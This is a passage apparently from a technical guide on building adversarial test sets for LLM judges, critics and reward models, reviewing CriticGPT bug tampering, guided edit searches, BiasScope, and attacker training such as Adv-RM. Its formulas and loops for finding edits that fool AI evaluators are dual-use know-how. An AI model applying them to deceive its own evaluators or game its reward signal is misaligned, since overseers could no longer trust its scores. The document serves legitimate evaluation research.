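For the same reason, GPT-4's 20-point drop between the two sets doesn't measure the filter's effect. The natural and adversarial items come from different sources, and a model answering a different question makes different kinds of errors from those in ordinary preference data. Isolating the filter's effect would have required a control set of unfiltered candidates.

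Zeng and colleagues also warned that GPT-4 might have an unfair advantage on GPTOut because it had written that subset's wrong answers, but its scores show no large advantage. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 76.6% on GPTOut, the same as on GPTInst and slightly higher than on Manual. With the best prompt, it scored lower on GPTOut than on any other subset.

That prompt raised GPT-4's adversarial score to 82.8%. The prompt listed general rules, had GPT-4 write questions for checking the answers, and included a reference answer GPT-4 had written beforehand. This was still well below the 95% agreement between experts. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before choosing lowered its score, from 80.8% to 76.6% when the prompt included the rules. In its explanations, GPT-4 often favoured the more polished answer.

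Further experiments in the same paper show that one model's score on filtered items can be a poor guide to how hard those items are for other models. One set, again filtered against ChatGPT, contains instructions that deliberately ask for an unhelpful answer. With the rules in the prompt, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 20.3%, but the March 2023 version scored 84.7% and GPT-4 scored 97.5%. LLaMA-2, which had no role in the filter, scored only 5.9%.

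GPT-4 had much more trouble with two-digit sums in base 9, where the difficulty lies in the task itself. With the same prompt, it picked the right sum in only 21.3% of cases, but it reached 93.5% with the prompt that added checking questions and a reference answer. Choosing a task that exposes a known weakness can therefore sometimes produce harder items than filtering a large pool, although a better prompt may then remove the difficulty.

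### Newer scores

The most recent published scores come from small judges. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to compare answers. They then trained both models further on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and put more weight on correcting verdicts that the model's internal activity indicated were unreliable. The next table gives both models' scores on LLMBar's adversarial items, again with the four subsets weighted equally.

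| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as a judge | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| The same, then standard preference training | 59.6 | 57.1 |
| The same, then the method of Xu and colleagues | 65.0 | 70.2 |

Three years after LLMBar appeared, these judges still scored below GPT-4's original 73.1%, although they are small models and the prompts differ. Without the new method, the larger model did no better than the smaller one. The method's 13-point gain over standard preference training shows that a model's score on these items can change a lot at the same size.

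The evidence for stronger models is only indirect. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran 13 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat, on the adversarial items. To test whether judges that contradict themselves also make more mistakes, they measured how often a judge's preference changed when the two answers swapped places, and how many of its preferences would have to change to make them all consistent. These two measures had rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.79 with the error rate on LLMBar.

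Correlations this strong suggest that LLMBar could still separate these judges in late 2025. They don't show how well the best judges did, because the 13 judges also included much weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3 Haiku. Feng and colleagues describe the quality differences in LLMBar as coarse, and they used the easier half of their own benchmark for this comparison.

### Bugs that a critic misses at least once in three tries

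In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had the person who wrote each error also test it on the model. They were training a critic, a language model that reads a programming question and an answer and comments on the answer's problems. The critic gives no overall verdict, so a miss means that its comments don't mention the inserted bug.

The researchers call the procedure tampering:

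1. A contractor receives an answer written by ChatGPT that consists largely of Python code.
2. The contractor edits the code to insert a subtle bug.
3. The contractor describes the bug in writing, as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
4. The contractor runs a critic on the edited code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three samples.
5. The same contractor rates three critiques written by models, alongside one made from their own description of the bug.

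The researchers used most of the resulting data to train the critic, called CriticGPT, and held some back for testing. The written description of each bug served as the answer key. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned the described bug than on whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints.

The researchers report that testing the bugs on a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler, both to the researchers and to the models. But they didn't strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, and they changed the critic twice during the work. Contractors tested many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early CriticGPT, so the "selected" bugs had to go undetected by critics of different strength.

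McAleese and colleagues found that a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the inserted bug, and also more likely to include a problem that doesn't exist. A critic that misses a bug when it writes two comments might catch it when it writes five. A builder who uses this kind of filter should therefore fix the length of the critiques and report it with the target judge's other settings.

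Human reviewers who had not been told where to look also missed many of the inserted bugs. These contractors had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, yet they caught substantially fewer bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT. The researchers attribute this mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

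### What the one-in-three rule lets through

If the critic catches a certain bug 90% of the time, the chance that it does so in all three samples is 0.9³, or 73%. The bug therefore has a 27% chance of being missed at least once and passing the rule. On a fresh run, the critic still has a 90% chance of catching it, an example of regression on retest.

The table shows the percentage of bugs that pass this rule and stricter ones, depending on how often the critic catches them. The last column applies LLMBar's threshold of at least four wrong verdicts out of eight.

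| Caught per run | At least 1 miss in 3 | At least 2 in 3 | All 3 | At least 4 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 66 | 22 | 3 | 19 |
| 50% | 88 | 50 | 13 | 64 |
| 30% | 97 | 78 | 34 | 94 |
| 10% | 99.9 | 97 | 73 | 99.96 |

The calculation assumes that runs are independent and have the same chance of a catch. This is realistic for repeated samples from one critic, but less so for LLMBar, whose eight verdicts came from four related judges. Those judges probably made many of the same mistakes, so easy items would have passed more often than the last column shows.

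The one-in-three rule keeps a bug if the critic misses it in at least one of three samples, and how many easy bugs it lets through depends on the pool. For example, nine-tenths of the inserted bugs might be easy, with a 90% chance of being caught in each sample, while the rest have only a 30% chance. The rule would then keep 34% of all the bugs, and 71% of those kept would be easy. If the critic had to miss a bug in all three samples, only 3% of the bugs kept would be easy, but just 3.5% of the pool would pass, so the builder would need about ten times as many candidates for a benchmark of the same size.

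Contractors can also keep trying until a bug passes. Someone who inserts five easy bugs one after another, each with a 90% chance of being caught per run, has a 79% chance that at least one passes. If the records show only that bug, it looks hard to catch.

A loose rule has an advantage for training because the contractors rank critiques against each other, which works best when some critiques mention the bug and others don't. If the critic always misses a bug, the contractors have no good critique from the model to reward. But a benchmark of hard errors needs a stricter rule, or at least an estimate of each item's miss rate from new runs.

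### Can a model spot the tampering without understanding the bug?

Edits can leave traces unrelated to the error. For example, a contractor might format code differently from ChatGPT, and a judge could then flag the edited version for its formatting alone. A judge could also miss an error because the edited version looks especially tidy, and the filter would then keep that edit.

To check whether tampering left obvious traces, McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators, models that predict whether someone has tampered with a piece of code. Half of the test examples were tampered with, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Small discriminators did poorly, and performance improved steadily with size. The small models' poor results suggest that the tampering left no obvious traces, since even a small model should learn to spot those easily. The larger models may have done better because they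 understood the bugs or because they picked up traces too faint for a small model.

The researchers also looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of these. A discriminator's score is therefore a poor substitute for running the judge, and dropping every edit a discriminator could recognise might also remove many fair test items.

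The builder could run the same check on the trial summary by training a small classifier on original and edited summaries without the trial reports. Since "enrolled" is wrong only when compared with the report, a classifier that did much better than chance would have found a pattern in the edits, such as a habit of replacing "completed" with "enrolled". Adding sound summaries that contain "enrolled" would remove that clue.

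### Inserted bugs and naturally occurring ones

A benchmark of planted errors is most useful if a judge's success on them predicts its success on errors models make on their own. McAleese and colleagues tested this with a second set of programming answers from ChatGPT. A human rater had already given each answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem in it.

The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the naturally occurring ones and harder for people to catch. Critics also looked better on them. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs.

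Part of this gap comes from how the researchers obtained the natural bugs. A person had already noticed each one, which favours bugs that are easy for people to spot. The comparison is therefore between bugs that a critic had missed at least once and bugs that a reviewer had found, and neither set is a random sample of ChatGPT's mistakes.

Both sets leave out mistakes that nobody had noticed, and there seem to be quite a few such mistakes. McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer together with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. A single rater's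 approval is therefore weak evidence that an original is free of errors before a builder plants new ones.

The researchers acknowledge as a key limitation that the inserted bugs are distributed quite differently from natural model errors. They suggest training models to insert the bugs instead, since a model might produce bugs closer to the errors it usually makes.

The difference between inserted and natural bugs also affected what CriticGPT learned. The version trained without an additional search over possible critiques improved on ChatGPT more for inserted bugs than for natural ones. It had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could even be less complete than ChatGPT's, which the researchers attributed partly to a more cautious style and partly to less training. Testing it only on inserted bugs would have shown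 a clear improvement without revealing the errors it no longer mentioned.

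## Using the judge's verdicts to guide the next edit

A guided search passes each verdict back to the editing model, which uses it to choose the next edit. A filter only discards the edits that the judge rejects, so if nine versions of the trial summary are rejected, the tenth is no more likely to get through, because the editing model never receives the judge's objections.

If feedback from each attempt raised the next edit's chance of getting past the judge by five percentage points, from 5% on the first edit to 30% on the sixth, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of the six got past. A filter with a constant 5% chance per edit would need about 23 edits to reach the same probability. Progress may not be this steady, though, and feedback can also steer the search towards edits that the judge is right to accept.

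### The general loop

```
for each sound answer a:
    x = a with a first planted error
    history = empty
    while some of the budget for a remains:
        v = the judge's verdict on x, with any score or explanation
        if v is a miss, x still contains an error and x is plausible:
            keep x and go to the next answer
        add x and v to history
        x = a new edit, written with the help of history
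```

For the trial summary, the first edit might be "Of the 40 patients enrolled, 28 recovered." The judge rejects it and explains that 60 patients enrolled. The editing model then avoids the word "enrolled" and writes "The trial had 40 patients, and 28 recovered." The judge rejects this too, but accepts the third version, "Of 40 patients, 28 recovered."

But the third version is no longer clearly false. It leaves out who the 40 patients were, and people could disagree about whether that is an error. The easiest way to stop a judge from objecting to an error is to remove the error, so the loop needs a check that it is still there. The target judge can't do this check, because the search is designed to find cases where that judge is wrong.

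Searches differ mainly in how they choose the next edit. The example call counts in the table are for one run of the judge per item.

| Method | Feedback it needs | Judge calls | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite one version step by step | A verdict, preferably with an explanation | One per edit | The error fades until nothing is wrong |
| Keep several versions and extend the best | A score or miss rate that can rank them | 60 for three rounds with four versions and five edits of each | The surviving versions become near-copies |
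| Evolve candidates by mutation and selection | Scores on many items, preferably with explanations | 2,000 for ten rounds with ten candidates and 20 items | The winners all exploit one quirk of the judge |
| Train a model to write the edits | A numerical reward for every edit | Thousands during training | The model repeats one trick or writes implausible text |

The builder can't use accept or reject verdicts alone to rank versions that the judge has rejected. The builder can run the judge repeatedly on each version and rank the versions by how often it misses the error, but four runs per version would increase the 60 calls in the second row to 240. To avoid near-copies, the builder can keep only the best version for each type of error.

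### CompliBench: rewriting with comments from two judges

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CompliBench*, built a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which an agent breaks some of its company's rules. The judge has to find the turns where this happens. The search changes the agent's rules and lets the agent write the faulty reply:

1. A language model writes several altered versions of a rule, each meant to contradict the original.
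2. The agent answers the same turn again, following an altered rule.
3. One judge compares the old and new replies and decides whether the agent's behaviour has really changed.
4. A second judge, the target judge, reads the original rule and looks for a violation.
5. If the first judge confirms a change and the second finds no violation, the search keeps the altered rule. If no version succeeds, a model writes new ones with the help of both judges' comments, for up to three rounds.

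With n versions per round, one turn costs up to 6n judge calls.

The third step is the weak point, because a changed reply can still follow the rule. Yang and colleagues give the example of changing a rule that allows at most three options so that it allows only two. The agent's reply changes but still follows the original rule, so the target judge correctly finds nothing wrong, and the search would count this as a success. They tell the writing model to avoid such overlaps, but the search doesn't test for them. A human expert who reviewed 100 of the search's outputs agreed with the first judge on 97 and with the target judge on 84. Neither figure gives the share of kept items that break the rule.

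The finished benchmark has 318 conversations, averaging 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations each. The best general-purpose judge, Gemini-3-pro, flagged 91% to 95% of the violations, depending on the industry. GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84%, and GPT-4o 51% to 57%. Gemini-3-pro found most of the violations even though the search had optimised the altered rules against a judge that missed them. One reason may be that the agent later applied the altered rules in new conversations, so the search never ran the target judge on the final replies.

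Yang and colleagues conclude that even leading models struggle, citing the share of conversations that a judge gets completely right, which was only 49% to 57% for Gemini-3-pro. This measure is very strict, because a judge with an independent 96% chance of being right on each turn would get only half of 17-turn conversations completely right.

### PENUMBRA: small edits that change the verdict

*PENUMBRA* (Rhodes, 2026) also rewrites answers step by step, but it searches for two nearly identical answers, one that follows a professional rule and one that breaks it. The search stops when the evaluators' verdict changes, whether or not the new verdict is right. Rhodes designed it after finding that a loop that rewarded evasion and novelty produced violations further and further from the borderline.

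In one example, a financial assistant must follow the rule "do not selectively omit material information". Its data shows that a company depends heavily on a few customers. One answer mentions valuation risk and cyclical demand but not this dependence. The other adds the words "customer concentration issues". Both answers disclose risks, so a keyword search can't identify which one breaks the rule.

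Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, judge every answer using a written checklist for the rule. They can both find a violation, both find none, or disagree. Rhodes treats disagreement as a sign that the answer is borderline.

An evaluator's stated confidence would take less compute to obtain than disagreement between two evaluators, but it didn't work as a signal. Rhodes tested it on 77 compliant answers written to be clear, cautiously worded or borderline. Average confidence was 0.94 for the clear answers and 0.93 for the other two groups. Across the same groups, the share of answers on which two evaluators disagreed rose from 0% to 3% to 9%. This is only weak support for using disagreement, since the percentages correspond to about three answers in total. The two evaluators also came from different companies, whereas those in the search came from the same one and probably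 disagree less often.

The search works as follows:

1. Start from an answer that both evaluators accept or both reject. Successive attempts alternate between the two kinds.
2. Ask a model to change a few words. It softens an answer that breaks the rule or tightens one that follows it. The edit must keep the questionable feature of the answer.
3. Have both evaluators judge the new version.
4. If the outcome is the same as before, continue from the new version with a larger edit budget. The budget grows from a few words to a clause, a sentence and finally a paragraph.
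5. If the outcome changes, save the last two versions as a pair, provided that their similarity is at least 0.5. If they are less similar, continue the search.

The pair consists of the last two versions because the final version and the starting answer were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.06. Since the budget only grows, the last edit has the largest allowance. Rhodes suggests dividing that edit into smaller parts to find a narrower pair.

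The second step is meant to stop the search from deleting the defect. The financial assistant example is hard to reconcile with this, because adding the missing risk repairs the omission.

### What PENUMBRA found

Rhodes ran the search on 60 rules written for the study and obtained 144 pairs, covering 47 of the rules. Ten of the other 13 rules never had a verified starting answer. In 78 pairs, both evaluators accepted one answer and rejected the other. In the remaining 66, they disagreed about one of the two. A smaller test on 18 rules for a clinical assistant gave 49 pairs, covering 15 rules.

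The two answers in a financial pair differed by a median of 14 words, compared with 378 when Rhodes asked a model directly for a compliant and a violating answer to the same scenario. This comparison probably overstates what the search contributes, because the direct request didn't ask for a small edit. The median pair also took only one step, so the verdict changed before the search had received any feedback on its edits. Rhodes acknowledges not having tested the obvious alternative of asking for a minimal edit that changes the verdict and having the same evaluators check it.

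The evidence for guidance is stronger for allocating the budget. Rhodes divided the task into cells, each combining one rule with one of five ways of breaking it ("obscure", "defer", "substitute", "vacuous" and "negate"). A cell is resolved when it has a pair. Within a rule, the search moves next to an unresolved cell. Across rules, it favours those where verdicts have changed most often per candidate, with an allowance for rules it has barely tried.

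In a separate test on 24 rules, Rhodes compared this adaptive allocation with an equal budget for every rule:

| Candidates judged | 50 | 100 | 200 | 250 | 309 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells resolved, adaptive | 6 | 11 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Cells resolved, equal budget | 2 | 3 | 13 | 20 | 24 |

The adaptive search had resolved 24 cells after 181 candidates, while the equal-budget search needed all 309. With two evaluators, that is 362 judge calls instead of 618, excluding extra calls to investigate disagreements. Rhodes reports only one run of each method, so the exact saving is uncertain. The 144 pairs come from the equal-budget run, so the saving doesn't apply to them.

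Adaptive allocation directs more of the search to rules where the verdict changes easily, so those rules will tend to supply more of the benchmark's items. An average over all items then gives little information about the rules that were hard to search.

### Are the pairs harder to judge?

Rhodes expected violations this close to compliance to be harder to catch. To test this, Claude Opus 4.6, a third model that had played no part in the search, judged the 78 pairs with opposite verdicts. It missed 3 of the 78 violations, compared with none of 49 from direct prompting, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

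The third model did much worse on the compliant answers, calling 41% of them violations, compared with 2% of those from direct prompting. Its discrimination was therefore about 0.55 on the searched pairs and 0.98 on the others. Either the third model raises false alarms on close cases, or the two evaluators accepted answers that do break the rule. We can't tell which without human verdicts, and Rhodes advises against using the pairs as training data.

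The 66 pairs with a disagreement are even less reliable. When the evaluators rejudged texts from an earlier version of the collection, only 69% of the disagreements recurred. A search that stops at the first change of verdict will sometimes stop because of random variation, so a builder should repeat the final verdicts before keeping a pair.

The edits also left a clue unrelated to the rules. In 76% of the pairs, the violating answer is longer, because softening an answer usually adds cautious phrases. A judge that always rejected the longer answer would therefore get 76% of the 78 pairs right.

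Pushing the search towards variety helps only with the kind of variety the builder specifies. In a comparison on 11 rules, with 88 attacks from each method, the guided search covered 33 combinations of a rule and a way of breaking it, and direct prompting covered 23. Rhodes then counted how many of the separate conditions within the rules the attacks had touched, which the search had not been instructed to cover. Direct prompting touched 23 and the search touched 20. Each attack from the search also cost about 16 times as much as one from direct prompting.

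### BiasScope: searching for types of edit

A search can also look for a type of edit that works on many answers. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, searched for biases, meaning features that lead a judge to prefer the worse answer. The search starts with a list of seven known biases and extends it:

1. A helper model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, takes pairs of answers and rewrites the worse answer in each to appeal to a bias from the list, while trying to keep it worse.
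2. The target judge compares the two answers and explains its choice.
3. When it picks the worse answer, it has to justify that choice in more depth. The helper reads the justification and names any new bias it finds.
4. The helper merges biases that are nearly the same.
5. The helper applies each new bias to JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct labels. If the target judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

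One of the biases found this way was a preference for new or unusual information. The last step makes the method require a lot of computation, because the judge has to evaluate the whole test set for every candidate bias.

Lai and colleagues ran up to four rounds against each of seven small open models and found between 14 and 48 biases per model. The error rate on JudgeBench rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's error rate rose from 42% to 53%, slightly worse than random guessing.

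These increases are probably somewhat too high. Lai and colleagues added a bias to their list if it raised the error rate at all, so a change with no real effect could pass by luck. They then measured the average effect on the same test set they had used to select the biases. They report checks that rule out longer answers and accidentally changed solutions as explanations for the increases.

They also used the method to build JudgeBench-Pro, a harder benchmark checked by strong models and human reviewers. Four of five leading models did no better on it than random guessing, and the average error rate was 25.9% higher than on JudgeBench.

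### Evolving a program that writes the test items

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the promising ones and drops the rest. Oj, Jain and colleagues (2026) used such a search in *Generative Adversarial Loops* to find inputs on which faster, approximate ways of running a language model fail. They didn't test judges, but a benchmark builder could use much of the method.

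One search tool is GEPA, in which a language model reads records of earlier failures and proposes a specific change. GEPA keeps each candidate that does best on some part of the data, even if its overall average is lower, which makes the candidates less likely to all converge on one trick.

For tasks with long texts, each candidate was a program that generates test items. People can read the program to see which pattern causes the failure, and the right answer is known because the program put the relevant information into the text. One program placed an up-to-date list in the middle of a long text and an outdated version, clearly marked as stale, at the end. The test question was about the up-to-date list. The full model scored 93%, but with a compressed memory it scored 35%.

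An item counted only if the full model did well on it and beat the approximate version by a set margin. A builder could apply the same rule to judges:

D(reference judge) > t and D(reference judge) − D(target judge) > g

D is the share of runs in which a judge catches the error, t is the minimum D for the reference judge, and g is the smallest gap in D between the reference judge and the target judge that counts. The reference judge could be the target judge itself, given only the passage about enrolment. If it catches the error in 95% of runs with that passage and in 30% with the whole report, the gap is 65 percentage points.

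This rule removes most edits that no longer contain an error, because a sound reference judge has no error to detect in them. The reference judge must also accept the original answers. But the rule excludes every error that the reference judge misses.

For the trial summary, the program could generate reports with different numbers of enrolled and completed patients, place the two numbers far apart in the text, and write summaries that mix them up. The numbers would determine the gold label, so no model would be needed to check whether an error is real. But the generated reports might be less varied than real ones.

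Oj and colleagues also recorded how much money the search spent before it found a failure, which they call a cost certificate. With GPT Luna as the searching model, finding a 50-point gap for the compression method FastKVZip cost 20 cents on average. Small, cheap models found failures more effectively than large ones. The cost depends on the searching model and its instructions, and a better search might find the same failure for less. Reporting it is still more informative than reporting only that a search succeeded, because it shows how little effort was enough.

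In a second part of the loop, a coding agent repaired the algorithm and the search started again. The first repair of another compression method raised its score on the first set of failures from 25% to 85%. The search then found a second set on which the repaired version scored 25% and the unrepaired one 45%. Good results on known failures therefore did not reliably predict good results on the failures found by the next search. A second repair brought the scores on the two sets to 95% and 100%.

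### Training a model to write errors

The most expensive option is to train a model to write the edits, with a reward for each one that gets past the judge.

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such a model depends on a penalty for harmless edits. They trained one model to turn correct steps in mathematical solutions into wrong ones, and a critic to catch the errors. To check that an error was real, they had another model complete the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The error counted only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeeded and none from the altered step did. They penalised the error-writing model both for harmless edits and for errors that the critic caught.

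The table shows how its success changed. The last column, the product of the other two, is the share of all attempts that produced a real error the critic missed.

| Error-writing model | Edits that were real errors (%) | Real errors missed by the first critic (%) | Real and missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training against the critic | 21.5 | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| After two rounds | 33.6 | 30.3 | 10.2 |
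| After one round without a penalty for harmless edits | 12.1 | 19.6 | 2.4 |

Training more than doubled the yield, but a model trained without the penalty for harmless edits did worse than it had before training. An error fails the check if the other model corrects it even once, so the method favours errors that make the rest of the solution go wrong.

The balance between the two models also matters. After one round, the improved critic missed only 13.2% of the real errors. When Chen and colleagues trained it further on data from this uneven contest, its accuracy on a separate benchmark fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. Using data from the weaker first critic instead raised accuracy to 77.7%.

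*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward that is lowest for harmless edits. The model that writes the errors receives −1 if the edited step is still correct and 0 if the step is wrong but the judge detects the error. A program decides whether the step is wrong by comparing it with a reference solution on names, numbers, order of operations and cosine similarity. Cosine similarity alone can miss a reversal of meaning.

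### Adv-RM: disagreement as a stand-in for low quality

Mathematical steps can be tested by completing the solution, but most answers have no such test. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model instead. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and the second one scores very low. The attacker receives

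R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ > T

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score and T is the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt. If R₁ is not above T, the attacker gets a lower reward than any successful answer would earn. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the second model's dislike counts for much more than the target's approval.

Both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model gets a reward of 1 + 20 = 21. An answer that scores 3 with the target and 2 with the second model gets 3 − 20 = −17. Its reward is low because both models score it highly, so it may be a good answer.

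Bukharin and colleagues ran a simulation in which another reward model defined true quality. Disagreement between the two models was strongly correlated with low quality in the attacker's answers (the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70), but it was almost useless as a signal for ordinary answers (−0.05). The method also can't find bad answers that both models overrate.

The researchers attacked three leading reward models. Human annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which answers, compared 50 pairs per method. An attack counted as successful if the reward model gave a higher score to the answer that the annotators considered worse. The success rates were 100% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. An attacker trained only to maximise the reward model's score succeeded in 18% to 24% of cases.

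A language model would have been a poor substitute for the annotators. Using Llama 405B to compare the answers gave a success rate of 24% against the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 83% using the annotators.

The threshold and the unequal weights were essential. In the simulation, the success rate under a strict definition fell from 93% to 73% when the researchers removed the final filtering of answers, to 16% when they removed the unequal weights, and to 0% when they removed the threshold.

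The successful answers were often absurd. One target gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. These are serious weaknesses in a model that supplies training rewards, but any reader would notice the faults. The formula does not constrain similarity or plausibility, so the attacker was not penalized for unconvincing text. A benchmark of subtle errors would need both constraints. It could, for example, let the attacker change only a few words of a sound answer.

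Bukharin and colleagues then used the attacks to repair the reward models. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer labeled as better and an attack labeled as worse, and trained a new model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

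Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety among the attacks. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. The researchers tested the repaired models with the same type of attack that had supplied the training examples, so a search with a different second model or tighter limits on the text might still find weaknesses.

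## Checking that each selected item is labelled correctly

Harmless edits can make up much of the finished benchmark even when they are rare among the search's candidates, because the judge filters out most real errors but almost no harmless edits.

### Why search gathers bad labels

Suppose a search produces 1,000 edited summaries and the builder labels all of them as errors. In 20 of them the edit introduces no error, as when "28 recovered" becomes "28 had recovered". The judge correctly accepts those 20 and misses 5% of the 980 real errors, which is 49. The builder selects the 69 items the judge accepted, so 29% of the selected items have the wrong gold label, compared with 2% of the pool.

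In general, the mislabelled share of the selected items is

h × a / (h × a + (1 − h) × m)

where h is the share of harmless edits in the pool, a is the share of those that the judge accepts, and m is its miss rate on real errors. In the example, h is 0.02, a is 1 and m is 0.05.

The problem gets worse as the judge improves, because a better judge makes fewer real misses while the harmless edits remain. The table keeps the same pool and changes only the miss rate. The last column assumes an audit that removes 90% of the mislabelled items and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones.

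| Judge's miss rate | Items selected | Mislabelled before the audit | Mislabelled after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 510 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 216 | 9% | 1% |
| 5% | 69 | 29% | 4% |
| 1% | 30 | 67% | 18% |

If the judge missed nothing, all 20 selected items would be mislabelled, and a perfect judge would score zero on them.

A guided search can also raise h, since making an edit harmless is an easy way to get it accepted. If 5% of the candidates were harmless instead of 2%, and the judge had a 5% miss rate, 51% of the selected items would have wrong labels.

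Of the original 69 items, the audit leaves about 47 that are correctly labelled and two that are mislabelled. A flawless held-out judge would then score 96%, compared with 71% without the audit. A judge that rejected every summary would score 100% either way, so wrong labels of this kind favour judges that raise many false alarms.

A search for changed verdicts gathers mislabelled neutral edits in the same way.

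### How many adversarial texts survived human checks in AdvGLUE

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how often edits that fool a model are faulty. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, predates the use of language models as judges. It tests classifiers on five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. One task is deciding whether a film review is positive. Most of the edits were meant to leave the right answer unchanged.

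Wang and colleagues first ran automatic filters on edits that had fooled one of three attacked models. Each edit also had to fool the other two models, and edits to individual words could change no more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then answered each remaining item. The researchers kept an item only if at least four workers agreed and their answer matched the original label.

The table shows results for single-word edits, averaged over five attack methods. The second column gives the percentage of successful attacks that reached the workers. The other columns divide those items by outcome and are calculated from the removal rates at each stage.

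| Task | Reached the workers | Workers split | Workers agreed on another answer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 22 | 36 | 18 | 47 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 15 | 37 | 31 | 32 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 19 | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| The same, smaller dataset (RTE) | 23 | 32 | 26 | 42 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 18 | 52 | 18 | 30 |

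Between 18% and 31% of the reviewed items had a clearly wrong label, so the 29% in the invented example is not extreme. In every task, more items failed because the workers disagreed than because the label was clearly wrong.

Only 5% to 10% of the successful attacks survived the whole process. Automatic filters removed 77% to 85% before any worker saw them, often because an edit did not fool all three models. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the role of human review when it attributes the loss of about 90% to changed meanings and misled annotators.

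The rule probably rejected some good items too. On unedited MNLI items, a single worker was right about 80% of the time. If five such workers err independently, at least four will be right on only 75% of items, so the rule would reject a quarter of items even if nobody had edited them.

The share of items kept also depended on the type of edit. Depending on the task, the workers' checks kept 46% to 78% of the items that TextBugger had made with typing errors, but only 22% to 43% of those in which TextFooler had replaced words with supposed synonyms. These programs are much cruder than a current language model, so the exact rates may not apply to edits written today.

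Wang and colleagues report that agreement among the workers rose after the filtering. For sentiment, Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) doubled from 0.26 to 0.52. Some rise was inevitable because they had removed the items on which the workers disagreed. They also report that a randomly chosen worker matched the majority on 85% to 92% of the kept items, but the four-out-of-five rule alone guarantees about 80%, so an independent estimate would need new workers.

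### Running the audit

An audit has to establish that the edit did real damage and that the edited answer is still plausible. For the trial summaries, it could work as follows:

1. Mix the selected items with the control set and some unedited summaries, and shuffle them. If reviewers received only selected items, they would know that the judge had accepted every one. They should not see the judge's verdict or its explanation.
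2. Give two or more reviewers the trial report and both versions of the summary, without saying which version is the edited one. Ask which statements the report supports and whether the two versions differ in a way that matters.
3. Show the reviewers the recorded description of the edit, such as "gives the number who completed the trial as the number enrolled". Ask whether the original was right, whether the edited version is wrong, and what false conclusion a reader would draw. Compare that conclusion with the margin set before the search, here ten percentage points in the recovery rate.
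4. Have other readers rate the plausibility of the edited summary without the report, the original or the description.
5. Apply a rule for disagreement that was fixed in advance. For example, keep an item if at least four of five reviewers confirm the error, and remove it if experts remain split after seeing the description.
6. Record how many items each step removed, separately for the selected items and the control set.

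Reviewers need the description because people also overlook real errors, as the programmers who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues did. Without it, they would throw out the subtlest errors as harmless. But a description can lead a reviewer to see an error that isn't there. The builder can test for this by attaching false descriptions to a few neutral edits and counting how many the reviewers confirm.

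The plausibility test has to be separate because reviewers can agree on a label for a very odd text. In AdvGLUE, one attack changed a question about people who have "influenced" your life to people who have "infected" it. The item stayed in the benchmark with its original label because Wang and colleagues kept items with odd wording or typing errors if the workers agreed on the answer. That rule suits a test of robustness to noisy text, but the item would be a poor example of a subtle error.

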